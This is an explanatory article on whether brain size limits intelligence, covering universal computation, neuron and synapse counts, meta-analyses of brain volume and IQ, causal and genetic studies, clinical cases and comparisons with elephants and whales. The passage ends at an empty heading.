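# Brain size, transistor count and the limits of human intelligence

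## What would it mean for brain size to limit intelligence?

Researchers have long studied how brain size relates to intelligence in people and other animals. Intelligence here means skill at solving problems and learning. Nineteenth-century anatomists weighed the brains of the dead and measured skulls. Psychologists now compare brain scans with test scores, and biologists count the cells in the brains of different species. Computers raise a similar question about whether a bigger chip, meaning one with more electronic switches, could think better.

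People disagree about whether a larger brain, or a large enough machine, could have thoughts that no human could follow, however patiently they were explained. One side holds that the human brain has a fixed capacity and that some ideas exceed it, roughly as calculus exceeds a dog's. The other side, whose best-known advocate is the physicist David Deutsch, holds that a mind with a hundred times the hardware would work faster and consider more at once, but that a person could eventually understand anything it understood.

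### Three different claims

"Brain size limits intelligence" can mean that size accounts for differences between minds, such as why one person outscores another on a test or why monkeys solve puzzles that mice can't. It can mean that size puts an upper limit on performance, which includes how fast and accurately a mind works and how large a problem it can handle. Or it can mean that size puts an upper limit on range, the set of things a mind could compute or understand at all, given enough time and memory. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

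If two laptops differ only in their processors and memory, one might export a film in four minutes and the other in forty. Hardware accounts for the whole difference in speed, but given enough disk space, the slow laptop can export any film that the fast one can.

Something similar can happen with people. Suppose two people try to multiply 4,837 by 692 in their heads, and one succeeds while the other loses track of the carried digits. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that the first person's better memory comes from a bigger brain. Then brain size explains the difference between them and limits what each can do unaided. But with pencil and paper, both get 3,347,204, and with enough paper either could multiply numbers of any length.

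Brain size could also limit the intelligence of all humans while explaining little of the difference between them. Suppose every pocket calculator in a shop has an eight-digit display. The display limits the numbers they can show, but it doesn't explain why some are quicker than others, because it is the same on all of them. Similarly, even a very large study of people could find that brain size explains very little of the variation in intelligence and still leave open whether all human brains are too small to do some things. The brains in such a study don't differ much in size. *The Human Brain in Numbers*, by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009), puts the variation within a species at 10 to 50%, whereas brain size across mammals spans five orders of magnitude.

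Because range is defined as "given enough time and memory", it can include things no person will ever understand, such as a proof that would take ten thousand years to follow. Performance is therefore probably more useful for predicting what humans will achieve, while range matters for finding out whether the world contains things that people could never understand under any circumstances.

### Universal computers

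The idea that size might affect performance but not range comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. He proved that one such machine could imitate any other if someone wrote the other machine's rules on its tape. A machine with this property is called a universal computer, and it can run any program, given enough time and memory. A phone is universal, if one ignores its limited storage, so it can act as a timer or play chess, whereas a kitchen timer can only count down. An old phone could even run a program written for a new one by storing a description of the new phone's memory and working out, step by step, how each instruction changes it. The old phone might take a week to do what the new one does in a second, but it would get the same answer unless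 it ran out of storage, in which case it would get no answer. Even a universal computer can't solve every problem. Turing also showed that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and a larger machine can't overcome this limit either.

A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any program by hand, so in that limited sense people are universal too. It is much less clear whether carrying out the steps amounts to understanding anything, and much of the disagreement between Deutsch's side and its opponents is about that question.

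### How big is a human brain?

Brain size can be measured in several ways that don't always agree, but volume and mass are nearly interchangeable because brain tissue is only slightly denser than water. In Scientific American, *Does Brain Size Matter?* by the neuroscientist Christof Koch cites a scanning study of 46 adults in which the men's brains averaged 1,274 cubic centimetres (ranging from 1,053 to 1,499) and the women's averaged 1,131 (ranging from 975 to 1,398). Brains weighed after death differ even more. The novelist Ivan Turgenev's weighed 2,021 grams, while the writer Anatole France had a distinguished literary career with a brain about half that weight, at 1,017 grams.

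One can also count neurons, the nerve cells that do the brain's signalling. For years textbooks gave the human total as 100 billion. In 2007 Herculano-Houzel and a colleague asked senior neuroscientists where the number came from. Most thought the matter settled, but none could name an original source. Her laboratory breaks a brain region down into a uniform suspension, counts the cell nuclei in samples of it, and uses a marker protein to identify those that belong to neurons. It estimates that an adult man's brain has about 86 billion neurons. Roughly 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer part on which language and reasoning depend, has only about 16 billion, although it makes up 82% of the brain's mass.

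The figure of 86 billion is now nearly as famous as the old 100 billion, and it rests on four brains. The mathematician Alain Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked out what four brains can support. The sample mean was 86.1 billion and the standard deviation 8.1 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the true mean is then

$$86.1 \pm 3.18 \times \frac{8.1}{\sqrt{4}},$$

or about 73 to 99 billion (the 3.18 is the multiplier that statisticians use for a sample of four). The only other whole-brain count he could find used the same method on five elderly women and gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion. In those five brains mass was a poor guide to the number of neurons: the lightest, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. Roberto Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, whose group counted the women's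 brains, defends the familiar figure while recommending that people use it cautiously. It seems fine as a rough size and a bad foundation for any argument that needs the second digit. The cortical count is no firmer. A review, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each of them individuals varied by 100% or more.

Last, there are synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. The best counts are for the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cerebral cortex. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion in five young men, and *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives about 150 trillion. For the whole brain, the usual figure is on the order of 10<sup>14</sup>, or 100 trillion, which AI Impacts, a research group,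 describes as much less precise than the neuron count. That figure is smaller than the counts for the neocortex alone, so it must be imprecise, and the true number is probably somewhere in the hundreds of trillions.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between two brains. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza et al., 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human's and has about three times as many neurons, 257 billion. But 97.5% of those neurons are in the cerebellum. Outside it, the elephant has about 6 billion, compared with about 17 billion in a human.

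A computer chip's nearest equivalent of a neuron count is its number of transistors. A transistor is an electronic switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. Four transistors can be wired into a gate whose output is 0 only when both of its inputs are 1, and engineers can build a circuit for any logical operation from copies of that gate. Other small groups of transistors store a single 0 or 1. The comparison with neurons is loose because a transistor typically has one controlling input, while a neuron in the neocortex has around 7,000 synaptic connections, according to BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*.

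### What test scores and correlations can show

For people, intelligence in this comparison almost always means IQ. Psychologists noticed early in the twentieth century that people who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on quite different ones, such as completing patterns or repeating lists of digits. They summarise this overlap statistically with a single number for each person, called the general factor or g, which doesn't by itself identify anything in the brain. An IQ score estimates much the same thing, on a scale that test designers set so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The scores are fairly stable, and Koch notes that psychologists have obtained reliable results when retesting people nearly 70 years later.

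An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age, on a scale that has no zero or unit. A score of 120 means that someone did better than about 90% of their age group, not that they are 20% more intelligent than average. If everyone became twice as good at reasoning, the designers would rescale the tests and the average would still be 100. We can therefore learn something from IQ studies about differences between people, but almost nothing about whether intelligence has an upper limit or where it is.

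Researchers measure how closely brain size and IQ are related with the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from -1 to 1. A value of 1 means the two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means they have no straight-line relationship, and -1 means one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other. Koch gives r as 0.3 to 0.4 for brain volume and intelligence in healthy volunteers, so the share is 9 to 16%.

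IQ has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points. If the correlation between brain volume and IQ is 0.3, someone whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average has an expected IQ of 100 + 0.3 × 15, or 104.5. The typical error of that estimate is 15 × √(1 − 0.09), or about 14.3 points, compared with 15 points for a guess of 100 made without knowing anything about the person's brain. Measuring brain volume therefore barely improves the estimate for any particular person. A correlation of any size also leaves the cause open. Koch thinks it more likely that other factors cause both the larger brain and the higher score than that one causes the other.

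### From skulls to scanners

The modern history of the question usually starts with the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann's paper *On the Brain of the Negro, Compared with That of the European*, read to the Royal Society in June 1836. Tiedemann wrote that there was undoubtedly "a very close connexion" between the absolute size of the brain and the powers of the mind. His evidence came mostly from the extremes. The brain of the naturalist Georges Cuvier weighed 4 pounds 11 ounces in apothecaries' weight, about 1,850 grams, while those of two men with severe congenital intellectual disability weighed about 640 and 730 grams. This is weak support for a general rule. A disorder that stunts a brain's growth may well damage it in other ways, and one famous naturalist's brain is little evidence about people between the extremes. Tiedemann also knew that elephants and whales have larger brains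 than people, and that some small birds have larger brains for their body size, so he concluded that the brain's structure must matter too.

He mainly wanted to test the claim, made by Cuvier among others, that Africans were inferior to Europeans in intellect and closer to apes, and he rejected it. Others used the same kind of measurement to support claims of inferiority. Samuel George Morton, a physician in Philadelphia, measured the volume of skulls by filling them with seed and later with lead shot, and ranked races by the results. Paul Broca, in Paris, attributed women's lighter brains partly to lesser intellect. Scientists have since discredited the racial rankings, and differences in skull size between populations appear to be related more to climate than to mental ability. Koch reports that men's brains are on average about 150 grams heavier than women's, but that average IQ is the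 same.

Francis Galton, an English scientist who helped found the statistical study of human differences, tried the comparison on living people. In 1888 he compared Cambridge students' head measurements with their examination results and reported that the men with high honours had larger heads. But external head measurements include skin and bone, and examination results depend on schooling and effort as well as ability. IQ tests and, later, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) provided better measurements. MRI lets researchers measure the brains of living, healthy people who can also take an intelligence test. The question was well over a century old by the time MRI arrived, but VCU News' *VCU study shows big-brained people are smarter*, which announced work by the psychologist Michael McDaniel on brain volume and intelligence, still presented it as a search for evidence that Tiedemann had been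 right.

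## Are people with larger brains more intelligent?

People with larger brains are slightly more intelligent on average, if intelligence means scores on IQ tests and similar tests of reasoning. Researchers have compared brain scans with test scores in tens of thousands of people and have almost always found a positive correlation. They still disagree about how strong it is, with most estimates between about 0.2 and 0.4, and about how much of it exists because a larger brain makes people better at the tests.

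### How strong is the correlation?

The first MRI study of the question, in 1991, reported a correlation of 0.51 in 20 men and 0.33 in 20 women. With only 20 men, the 95% confidence interval around 0.51 runs from about 0.09 to 0.78, so the true correlation could have been anywhere from negligible to very strong. Estimates from even smaller groups can take almost any value. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) lists one set of unpublished results with a correlation of −0.67 in seven females and +0.67 in seven males.

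Researchers deal with this by meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives the larger ones more weight. Michael McDaniel's 2005 meta-analysis covered 1,530 healthy people and found a correlation of 0.33. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (2015), by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues, pooled 148 samples with more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. It included patients as well as healthy volunteers, and unpublished results that researchers supplied on request. In *Brain volume and intelligence*, Gignac and Bates (2017) reanalysed the data from its healthy adults, 2,305 people in 32 samples, and argued that the best estimate was about 0.40.

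*Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) used new scans of 13,608 adults over 40 from UK Biobank, a large British health study, instead of data from older studies. It found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and intelligence. The analysis followed a plan registered in advance, which makes it harder to try different methods until one gives an exciting result. A 2022 meta-analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues covered more than 26,000 people in 194 samples and found a correlation of 0.24 among healthy people.

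The table shows these estimates in IQ points, calculated by multiplying each correlation by 15. In the UK Biobank data, one standard deviation of brain volume is about 145 cubic centimetres, or roughly a small glass of wine.

| Estimate | People | Correlation | Extra IQ points predicted for a brain one standard deviation larger | Share of variance in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel, 2005 | 1,530 | 0.33 | 5.0 | 11% |
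| The 2015 meta-analysis | over 8,000 | 0.24 | 3.6 | 6% |
| Gignac and Bates | 2,305 | about 0.40 | 6.0 | 16% |
| Nave and colleagues | 13,608 | 0.19 | 2.9 | 2% |
| Pietschnig and colleagues (healthy samples) | 23,403 | 0.24 | 3.6 | 6% |

If brain size and IQ both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.24, the larger-brained of two randomly chosen people has the higher IQ about 58% of the time. With a correlation of 0.40, this rises to about 63%.

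The 2% in the fourth row looks like a mistake, because the square of 0.19 is 3.6%. But 0.19 isn't a plain correlation. It is the slope that remains after Nave and colleagues allowed for sex, age, height and ancestry, and those things themselves account for much of the variation in brain volume. Sex alone has a correlation of 0.62 with brain volume in their data. Only the part of brain volume that sex doesn't predict can add anything new to the prediction of scores, and that part is worth about

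$$0.19^2 \times (1 - 0.62^2) \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2%. Allowing for the other factors as well brings it down to the 2.1% that they report.

### Why do the estimates differ?

Gignac and Bates raised the estimated correlation between brain size and intelligence from 0.24 to 0.40 in three steps. Leaving out children and patients raised it to 0.27. Correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.30. Counting only the studies with the best intelligence tests raised it to 0.39, which they rounded to 0.40.

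Range restriction occurs when the people in a study are more alike than people in general. Psychologists often recruit students, for example, whose IQs vary less than everyone else's. This hides part of the correlation, much as height would seem to matter less in basketball to someone who had only watched professionals. If the standard deviation in the general population is *u* times the standard deviation in the sample, the usual correction is

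$$r_c = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}.$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.25 in a sample with a standard deviation of 12 IQ points, compared with 15 in the population. Then *u* is 1.25 and the corrected correlation is 0.31. This correction seems reasonable if we want to learn about people in general and know both standard deviations.

The third step matters most. A short or narrow test measures general intelligence badly, and the errors weaken any correlation with brain size. Gignac and Bates rated a test battery as excellent if it had nine or more tests, covered at least three kinds of ability and took 40 minutes or longer. After they corrected for range, the correlation was 0.21 in studies with fair tests, 0.32 in those with good tests and 0.39 in those with excellent tests. UK Biobank's main test has only 13 questions and takes two minutes. When people retook it, their scores correlated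 at only 0.60 to 0.69 with their earlier ones. Nave and colleagues corrected for this unreliability by dividing their estimate of 0.19 by the square root of 0.60, which raised it to 0.25.

But in the larger 2022 collection, the correlation didn't rise steadily from fair to excellent tests. Among healthy people, it was 0.33 for fair tests, 0.19 for good ones and 0.31 for excellent ones, though the figure for fair tests may be a fluke because only 563 people took them. A more serious problem is that studies with long test batteries tend to be small, and small studies overestimate correlations. Once Pietschnig and colleagues adjusted for each study's year and whether it had been published, the advantage of excellent tests shrank to about 0.06.

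Small studies overestimate the correlation between brain size and intelligence because researchers are more likely to publish striking results, and a small study needs to find a strong correlation by luck to get one. In the data behind the 2015 meta-analysis, published correlations averaged 0.30 and unpublished ones 0.17. Gignac and Bates replied with a test called a p-curve, which measures how far the statistically significant results are past the threshold for significance. If there were no real correlation and researchers had adjusted their analyses until they found one, many results would only just pass the threshold. Most passed it easily. This is good evidence that the correlation isn't zero, which hardly anybody in the dispute doubts, but much weaker evidence about whether it is 0.2 or 0.4.

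To find out how much these decisions matter, Pietschnig and colleagues ran the meta-analysis in all 432 ways they considered reasonable, varying the age group, health, test quality and statistical method. The correlation was positive every time and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. When they applied Gignac and Bates's method to the larger collection, they got a lower correlation than Gignac and Bates had, 0.34, because the newer studies had found weaker correlations than the older ones. Most of their methods of adjusting for missing studies gave estimates slightly below the headline figure, at 0.20 or 0.21 in two cases.

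I wouldn't be the first reader to find 432 meta-analyses a little excessive, but they do narrow things down.

A typical study would find a correlation of about 0.25 between brain size and intelligence test scores, and a long and varied set of tests would probably bring it nearer to 0.3. A value of 0.40 looks too high. These correlations don't measure the range of things a person can understand, which is partly why David Deutsch dismisses them.

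### Does a larger brain cause higher scores?

A correlation of 0.24 could exist even if brain size had no effect on intelligence. Well-fed children may grow larger brains and also do better at school. Groups with different ancestry may differ slightly in average head size and also, for unrelated reasons, in wealth and schooling. To account for ancestry, Nave and colleagues summarised each person's DNA with 40 numbers. Adjusting for these lowered the estimate only from 0.21 to 0.19, as did adjusting for place of birth and neighbourhood poverty instead. Factors that the study did not measure could still contribute to the correlation.

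Comparing siblings controls for many unmeasured factors at once, because siblings usually grow up in the same home and each inherits a random selection of their parents' genes. If wealth or ancestry produced the whole correlation, the sibling with the larger brain would score no higher on intelligence tests, on average, than the other. A study of 36 pairs of sisters in 2000 found no advantage for the sister with the larger brain, but a sample that small could easily miss a correlation of 0.2. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee et al., 2019) reports a within-family correlation of 0.18 among 1,022 people, after correcting for measurement error. In a second sample of 2,698 people, using head circumference, the correlation was 0.19. So a good part of the correlation remains within families. It could still come from things siblings don't share, such as an illness before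 birth, or from genes that affect brain size and intelligence separately.

Brain size and intelligence are genetically linked. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* compared genetic results on brain volume from 47,316 people with results on intelligence from 269,867. The genetic correlation, which measures how far the same variants affect both traits in the same direction, was 0.24, and 92 genes were associated with both. Many of those genes help to regulate cell growth. Such a gene might raise intelligence by enlarging the brain, or it might enlarge the brain but affect intelligence only by changing how neurons work.

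Researchers use Mendelian randomization to test whether brain size affects intelligence or intelligence affects brain size. The method relies on people receiving their genetic variants at conception, before school or income can have any influence. Researchers first find variants associated with a larger brain, then check whether people who carry them also score higher on intelligence tests. They estimate the effect of brain size by dividing a variant's association with test scores by its association with brain size. If a variant adds 0.05 standard deviations to brain size and 0.0065 to test scores, the estimate is 0.0065 / 0.05, or 0.13 standard deviations of test score for each standard deviation of brain size. Researchers average this estimate over many variants, and they can test the reverse effect by starting with variants linked to intelligence.

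Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, a preprint, did this for the surface area of the cortex, which is the area the folded sheet would cover if flattened. They found that one standard deviation more surface area raised intelligence by 0.13 standard deviations, about 2 IQ points, and that one standard deviation more intelligence raised surface area by 0.31 standard deviations. They also reported that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region important for working memory, has a significant causal effect on intelligence. However, the p-value was 0.0105, above the threshold of 0.0023 they had set to account for testing many regions, so this is only weak evidence.

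The method fails if the variants affect scores by some route other than brain size, as a gene for cell growth might. It can also fail because children who inherit variants linked to intelligence often have parents who carry them too, and those parents may provide more books and better schools. The backward analysis has an additional problem. If a variant enlarges the cortex, and the larger cortex raises intelligence, a large enough genetic study of intelligence will pick up that variant. Using it to test whether intelligence enlarges the cortex will then produce an apparent effect, even if there is none. The forward estimate is therefore easier to believe than the backward one. It also agrees with *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*, a 2021 study that linked genetically larger heads in infancy to better intelligence test results later.

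If intelligence did enlarge the cortex, education might be one way it happened. Britain ran something close to an experiment on this when it raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 on 1 September 1972. Teenagers born on or after 1 September 1957 had to stay for an extra year, while those born a day earlier could leave. In *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, Judd and Kievit (2025) looked for a sudden jump in brain measurements at that date of birth among UK Biobank participants. About five decades after the change, they found none in total brain volume, surface area, cortical thickness or any other measure. Earlier research they cite found that extra education raises intelligence by 0.14 to 0.35 standard deviations, so it seems that people can gain several IQ points without any change in the brain that a scan would show.

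The experiment was less sensitive than it sounds, because only about 10% of these participants would otherwise have left school at 15. If the extra year raised their intelligence by 0.35 standard deviations, and the backward estimate of 0.31 is right, their surface area would grow by 0.35 × 0.31, or about 0.11 standard deviations. The average for everyone born after the cutoff would rise by only a tenth of that, or 0.011. With around 5,100 people in a typical analysis, chance alone would shift the difference between the two groups by about 0.03. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect of schooling on the brain, but it can't distinguish a small effect from none.

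Together, the sibling and genetic studies make it likely that something about having a larger brain raises test scores a little. It is much less clear what, because larger brains differ from smaller ones in more than size.

### Why don't men have higher IQs than women?

According to Koch's figures, men's brains are on average 143 cubic centimetres larger than women's. In the UK Biobank data, an extra 100 cubic centimetres predicts a score 0.14 standard deviations higher on the test. If the same relationship held between the sexes, men would score about 0.2 standard deviations, or 3 IQ points, higher than women. Men and women have equal average IQs, but this is slightly weaker evidence against such a difference than it seems, because IQ test designers have traditionally dropped or balanced questions that favour one sex.

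Men and women also have similar average scores on UK Biobank's short test, which wasn't designed to make their averages equal. In the sample that Chou and colleagues used, men answered an average of 6.94 of the 13 questions correctly and women 6.71, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. The difference in cortical surface area was 1.27 standard deviations. The participants were volunteers who took a single test of verbal and numerical reasoning, so even the small difference in scores may not hold for people in general.

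Pietschnig and colleagues found the same correlation between brain size and scores, 0.26, in healthy men and healthy women. But the extra brain volume that men have on average brings them little or no advantage in scores. Nave and colleagues suggest that other features of women's brains make up for the difference, such as a thicker cortex. Cortical thickness seems a doubtful explanation, because women's cortex is only about 0.03 millimetres thicker and Chou and colleagues found that thickness has hardly any relationship with scores. Some of men's extra volume may simply come with a larger body, but nobody has shown what it does.

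### What else predicts test scores?

Grey matter volume is more strongly associated with intelligence than white matter volume. Grey matter contains the cell bodies of neurons and most of their synapses, while white matter consists mainly of the long fibres that connect distant regions. When Nave and colleagues entered them separately, grey matter had a coefficient of 0.13 and white matter 0.06. The volume of fluid in and around the brain had a coefficient of 0.05, which is odd if only the tissue matters, and may reflect how large the brain was when the person was younger.

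Measuring particular regions adds little. In Chou and colleagues' data, total surface area accounted for 2.7% of the variation in scores, and the best single region, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, accounted for 2.8%. Combining different kinds of measurement explains more of the variation. In *Beyond a bigger brain* (2015), Stuart Ritchie and colleagues studied 672 people in their early seventies and found that brain volume accounted for about 12% of the variation in general intelligence. Adding the thickness of the cortex, the condition of the white matter and several other measures raised the total to around 20%.

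Patterns of brain activity predict intelligence about as well. Julien Dubois and colleagues (2018), in *A distributed brain network predicts general intelligence from resting-state human neuroimaging data*, scanned the brains of 884 young adults at rest. They recorded which regions became more and less active together, which roughly indicates how strongly the regions are connected, and used this to predict about 20% of the variation in intelligence. The connections that helped predict intelligence were spread over much of the brain.

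Intelligence may also depend on the properties of individual neurons. Surgeons sometimes have to remove healthy cortex to reach deeper parts of the brain, and Natalia Goriounova and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, examined such tissue from a few dozen patients who had taken IQ tests. Patients with higher scores tended to have neurons with longer and more complex dendrites, the branches that receive signals, and those neurons kept firing quickly under repeated use. But Erhan Genç and colleagues (2018) used a special kind of MRI to estimate the density of dendrites in 259 healthy people and found sparser branching in those with higher scores. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since the first concerns single cells in one region and the second concerns the average over the whole cortex, but they don't yet provide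 a simple account of how the brains of more intelligent people differ.

Genç and colleagues interpret sparse branching as a sign of efficiency. The idea goes back at least to 1988, when Richard Haier and colleagues measured how much glucose the brains of eight men used during a difficult reasoning test and found that the men who did best used the least. The sample was tiny, and later studies have given mixed results that depend on the task and on how hard people find it. The number of neurons might well predict scores better than brain volume does, as it seems to when biologists compare species, but nobody can count the neurons in a living person.

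### People with much less brain tissue

The studies so far compare people whose brains differ by perhaps a few hundred cubic centimetres. Some people are missing far more than that. Surgeons occasionally treat severe childhood epilepsy with a hemispherectomy, in which they remove one half of the cerebrum or cut its connections to the rest of the brain. The operation usually weakens the opposite hand and removes half of the field of vision, but it affects intelligence less than one might expect. *The cognitive outcome of hemispherectomy in 71 children* (Pulsifer et al., 2004) compares IQ before and after surgery in 53 patients, and in 34 of them it changed by less than 15 points. The disease that had made surgery necessary was the best predictor of the outcome. Children whose brains had developed abnormally before birth did worse than children who had fallen ill later.

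Many of these children already had low scores, and the half that surgeons removed was damaged and was causing seizures that disturbed the other half. Removing it may have done little harm because it was contributing little. In young children, the remaining half can also take over some functions, including language, but this works much less well in adults. These cases therefore don't show that half of a healthy brain is spare. Still, some people who have had the operation hold jobs and carry on ordinary conversations, so half a cerebrum can be enough for language and a good deal of reasoning.

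In microcephaly, the whole brain is unusually small, due to causes such as a genetic fault or an infection before birth. Doctors diagnose it when the head's circumference is at least two or three standard deviations below average for age and sex. Helen Dolk (1991) analysed a large American study of children and found that about one in ten of those with a head circumference between two and three standard deviations below average had an IQ of 70 or less at age seven, as did about half of those more than three below.

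Severe microcephaly seems to involve more than a small brain. The faults that stop a brain from growing can also disturb how its cells arrange and connect. If size alone mattered, at a correlation of 0.24, the expected IQ for a child whose brain is three standard deviations below average would be 100 − 3 × 3.6, or about 89. With the usual spread around that figure, roughly 9% of such children would score 70 or less, but about half do. For the milder group, the same calculation gives about 7%, not far from the one in ten that Dolk found. The comparison is rough because head circumference is only a stand-in for brain volume.

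Some unusual cases involve hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up in the cavities inside the brain and presses the tissue outwards against the skull. *Is your brain really necessary?*, a 1980 news article in Science by Roger Lewin, reported on a student described by the British paediatrician John Lorber. The student had an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics, but Lorber said a scan showed a layer of brain only about a millimetre thick. *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet et al., 2007) described a 44-year-old French civil servant, married with two children, who went to hospital with a weak leg. Scans showed that fluid filled most of his skull. He managed an ordinary life, but his IQ was 75, lower than about 95% of people's, so his case doesn't show that someone can have average intelligence with hardly any brain.

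The main objection to both cases is that the tissue may be compressed rather than missing. Fluid that builds up over years can stretch and flatten the brain while many of its neurons survive, and a thin layer of tissue against the skull has more volume than it appears to on a scan. A sphere of 1,400 cubic centimetres has a radius of about 6.9 centimetres, and its outermost centimetre contains about 520 cubic centimetres, or 37% of the total. The average cortex in Chou and colleagues' sample had an area of 1,689 square centimetres and a thickness of 2.41 millimetres, giving a volume of about 407 cubic centimetres. All of it would fit into that outer centimetre, although most of the white matter wouldn't.

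The same arithmetic makes the account of Lorber's student harder to believe. A layer one millimetre thick would have a volume of only about 60 cubic centimetres, around a seventh that of a normal cortex. If someone earned a mathematics degree with so little tissue, it would be very hard to reconcile with the rest of this section. But the scanners of the 1970s were too coarse to measure such a thin layer reliably, and Lewin's article didn't include the measurements other researchers would need to check the claim.

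## Why do elephants and whales not outthink humans?

Brain size varies far more between species than between people. A rhesus monkey's brain weighs about 93 grams, a person's about 1,400, an African elephant's about 4,600 and a fin whale's about 7,100. If intelligence depended only on brain mass, elephants and whales would be much more intelligent than people. There is little sign that they are. However, intelligence here means success on tests designed for animals, and such tests would be difficult to give to a fin whale.

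Biologists have therefore looked for another brain measurement that ranks humans first. This is slightly risky, because humans are unusual in many ways and could rank first on a measurement that has nothing to do with intelligence. A better test is whether the measurement also ranks other animals in order of intelligence.

### Does it help to adjust for body size?

Large animals need more brain to run their bodies, so the simplest adjustment is to divide brain mass by body mass. According to *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures*, the brain makes up 1.86% of a man's weight and 1.25% of a bottlenose dolphin's. An elephant's is about 0.1%. But a mouse has about the same ratio as a person, and a shrew's is around 10%. Brain mass increases more slowly than body mass from smaller species to larger ones, so this ratio overstates the intelligence of small animals.

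The psychologist Harry Jerison instead compared an animal's brain with the brain one would expect for its body size. The encephalization quotient, or EQ, is actual brain mass divided by expected brain mass. With both masses in grams, his formula for mammals is

$$\text{expected brain mass} = 0.12 \times (\text{body mass})^{2/3}.$$

Surface area grows with mass to the power of 2/3. If an animal doubled in length and kept its shape, its mass would rise eightfold and its surface area fourfold, and 8<sup>2/3</sup> is 4. The same exponent makes sense for brain size if the brain mostly has to keep up with signals from the body's surface.

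A 65-kilogram person has an expected brain mass of 0.12 × 65,000<sup>2/3</sup>, or about 194 grams. If their brain weighs 1,350 grams, their EQ is 1,350 / 194, or about 7. A 5-tonne elephant has an expected brain mass of about 3,500 grams and an actual brain mass of about 4,600 grams, so its EQ is about 1.3.

Humans have the highest EQ of any species, followed by some dolphins, with values above 4. Some of the lower rankings are surprising. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues point out that an elephant's EQ is similar to that of a walrus, a camel or a squirrel, and that capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than great apes, even though great apes are better at solving problems.

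One reason is that EQ depends on the body as much as on the brain. If the person in the example gained 30 kilograms, their EQ would fall from 7 to 5.4, but they wouldn't become less intelligent. The same can happen as a species evolves. *Why big brains* cites evidence that brain size in carnivores has lagged behind body size, so a species with a low EQ may simply have grown larger recently. *Whatever you want*, a critical look at research on primate brain evolution, also finds that body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the differences in brain size between primates, which leaves little to study after adjusting for it.

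*A farewell to EQ* estimated how much extra brain a larger body needs by comparing the sexes in primate species whose males are much larger than females. If the two sexes are equally intelligent, the males' extra brain is what the larger body requires. Brain mass rose with body mass to the power of about 0.27, so an animal twice as heavy needs 21% more brain, whereas Jerison's formula gives 59%. A measure based on the lower figure fits primates' results on cognitive tests better than EQ does.

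This adjustment for body weight still doesn't explain why elephants don't outthink humans. A 5-tonne elephant weighs 77 times as much as a 65-kilogram person. By this rule, it would need 77<sup>0.27</sup>, or about 3.2, times as much brain to be equally intelligent. It has about 3.4 times as much, so it should be slightly more intelligent than we are. Some adjustment for the body may be necessary, but all of these measures wrongly treat a gram of elephant brain as equivalent to a gram of human brain.

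### How do researchers count neurons?

The number of neurons in a gram of brain varies widely. The traditional way to count them, stereology, is to slice the brain, count the cells in small sampled areas under a microscope, and scale up. This is slow, and neurons are packed more densely in some places than in others.

In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced the method her laboratory uses, which is to dissolve the tissue and count nuclei instead. The detergent breaks open the cells but, as *All brains are made of this* explains, leaves their nuclei intact. Each cell has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells. If a piece of cortex produces 50 millilitres of liquid with 2 million nuclei per millilitre, it contained 100 million cells. If the antibody that marks neurons attaches to 10% of the nuclei, 10 million of those cells were neurons. The method destroys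 all information about where the cells were, but uneven packing no longer matters because the liquid is uniform.

These counts showed that primate brains scale differently from those of rodents and most other mammals. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest figures. In non-primate mammals, the mass of the cortex rises with the number of its neurons to the power of 1.58, compared with 1.09 in primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a non-primate cortex about 38 times as heavy, but a primate cortex only about 12 times as heavy.

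The difference comes from the size of the neurons, since the brain's other cells are packed at nearly the same density in all mammals. In rodents and most other mammals, species with more neurons in the cortex also have larger ones, with longer branches, so fewer fit into each gram. In primates, the average size of the neurons hardly changes as their number grows, so primates can gain neurons without needing enormous heads. A baboon's brain weighs about 150 grams and has 2.9 billion neurons in its cortex, while a giraffe's weighs about 700 grams and has only 1.7 billion.

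By this rule, the human brain is roughly what one would expect of a very large primate brain.

### The elephant's cerebellum

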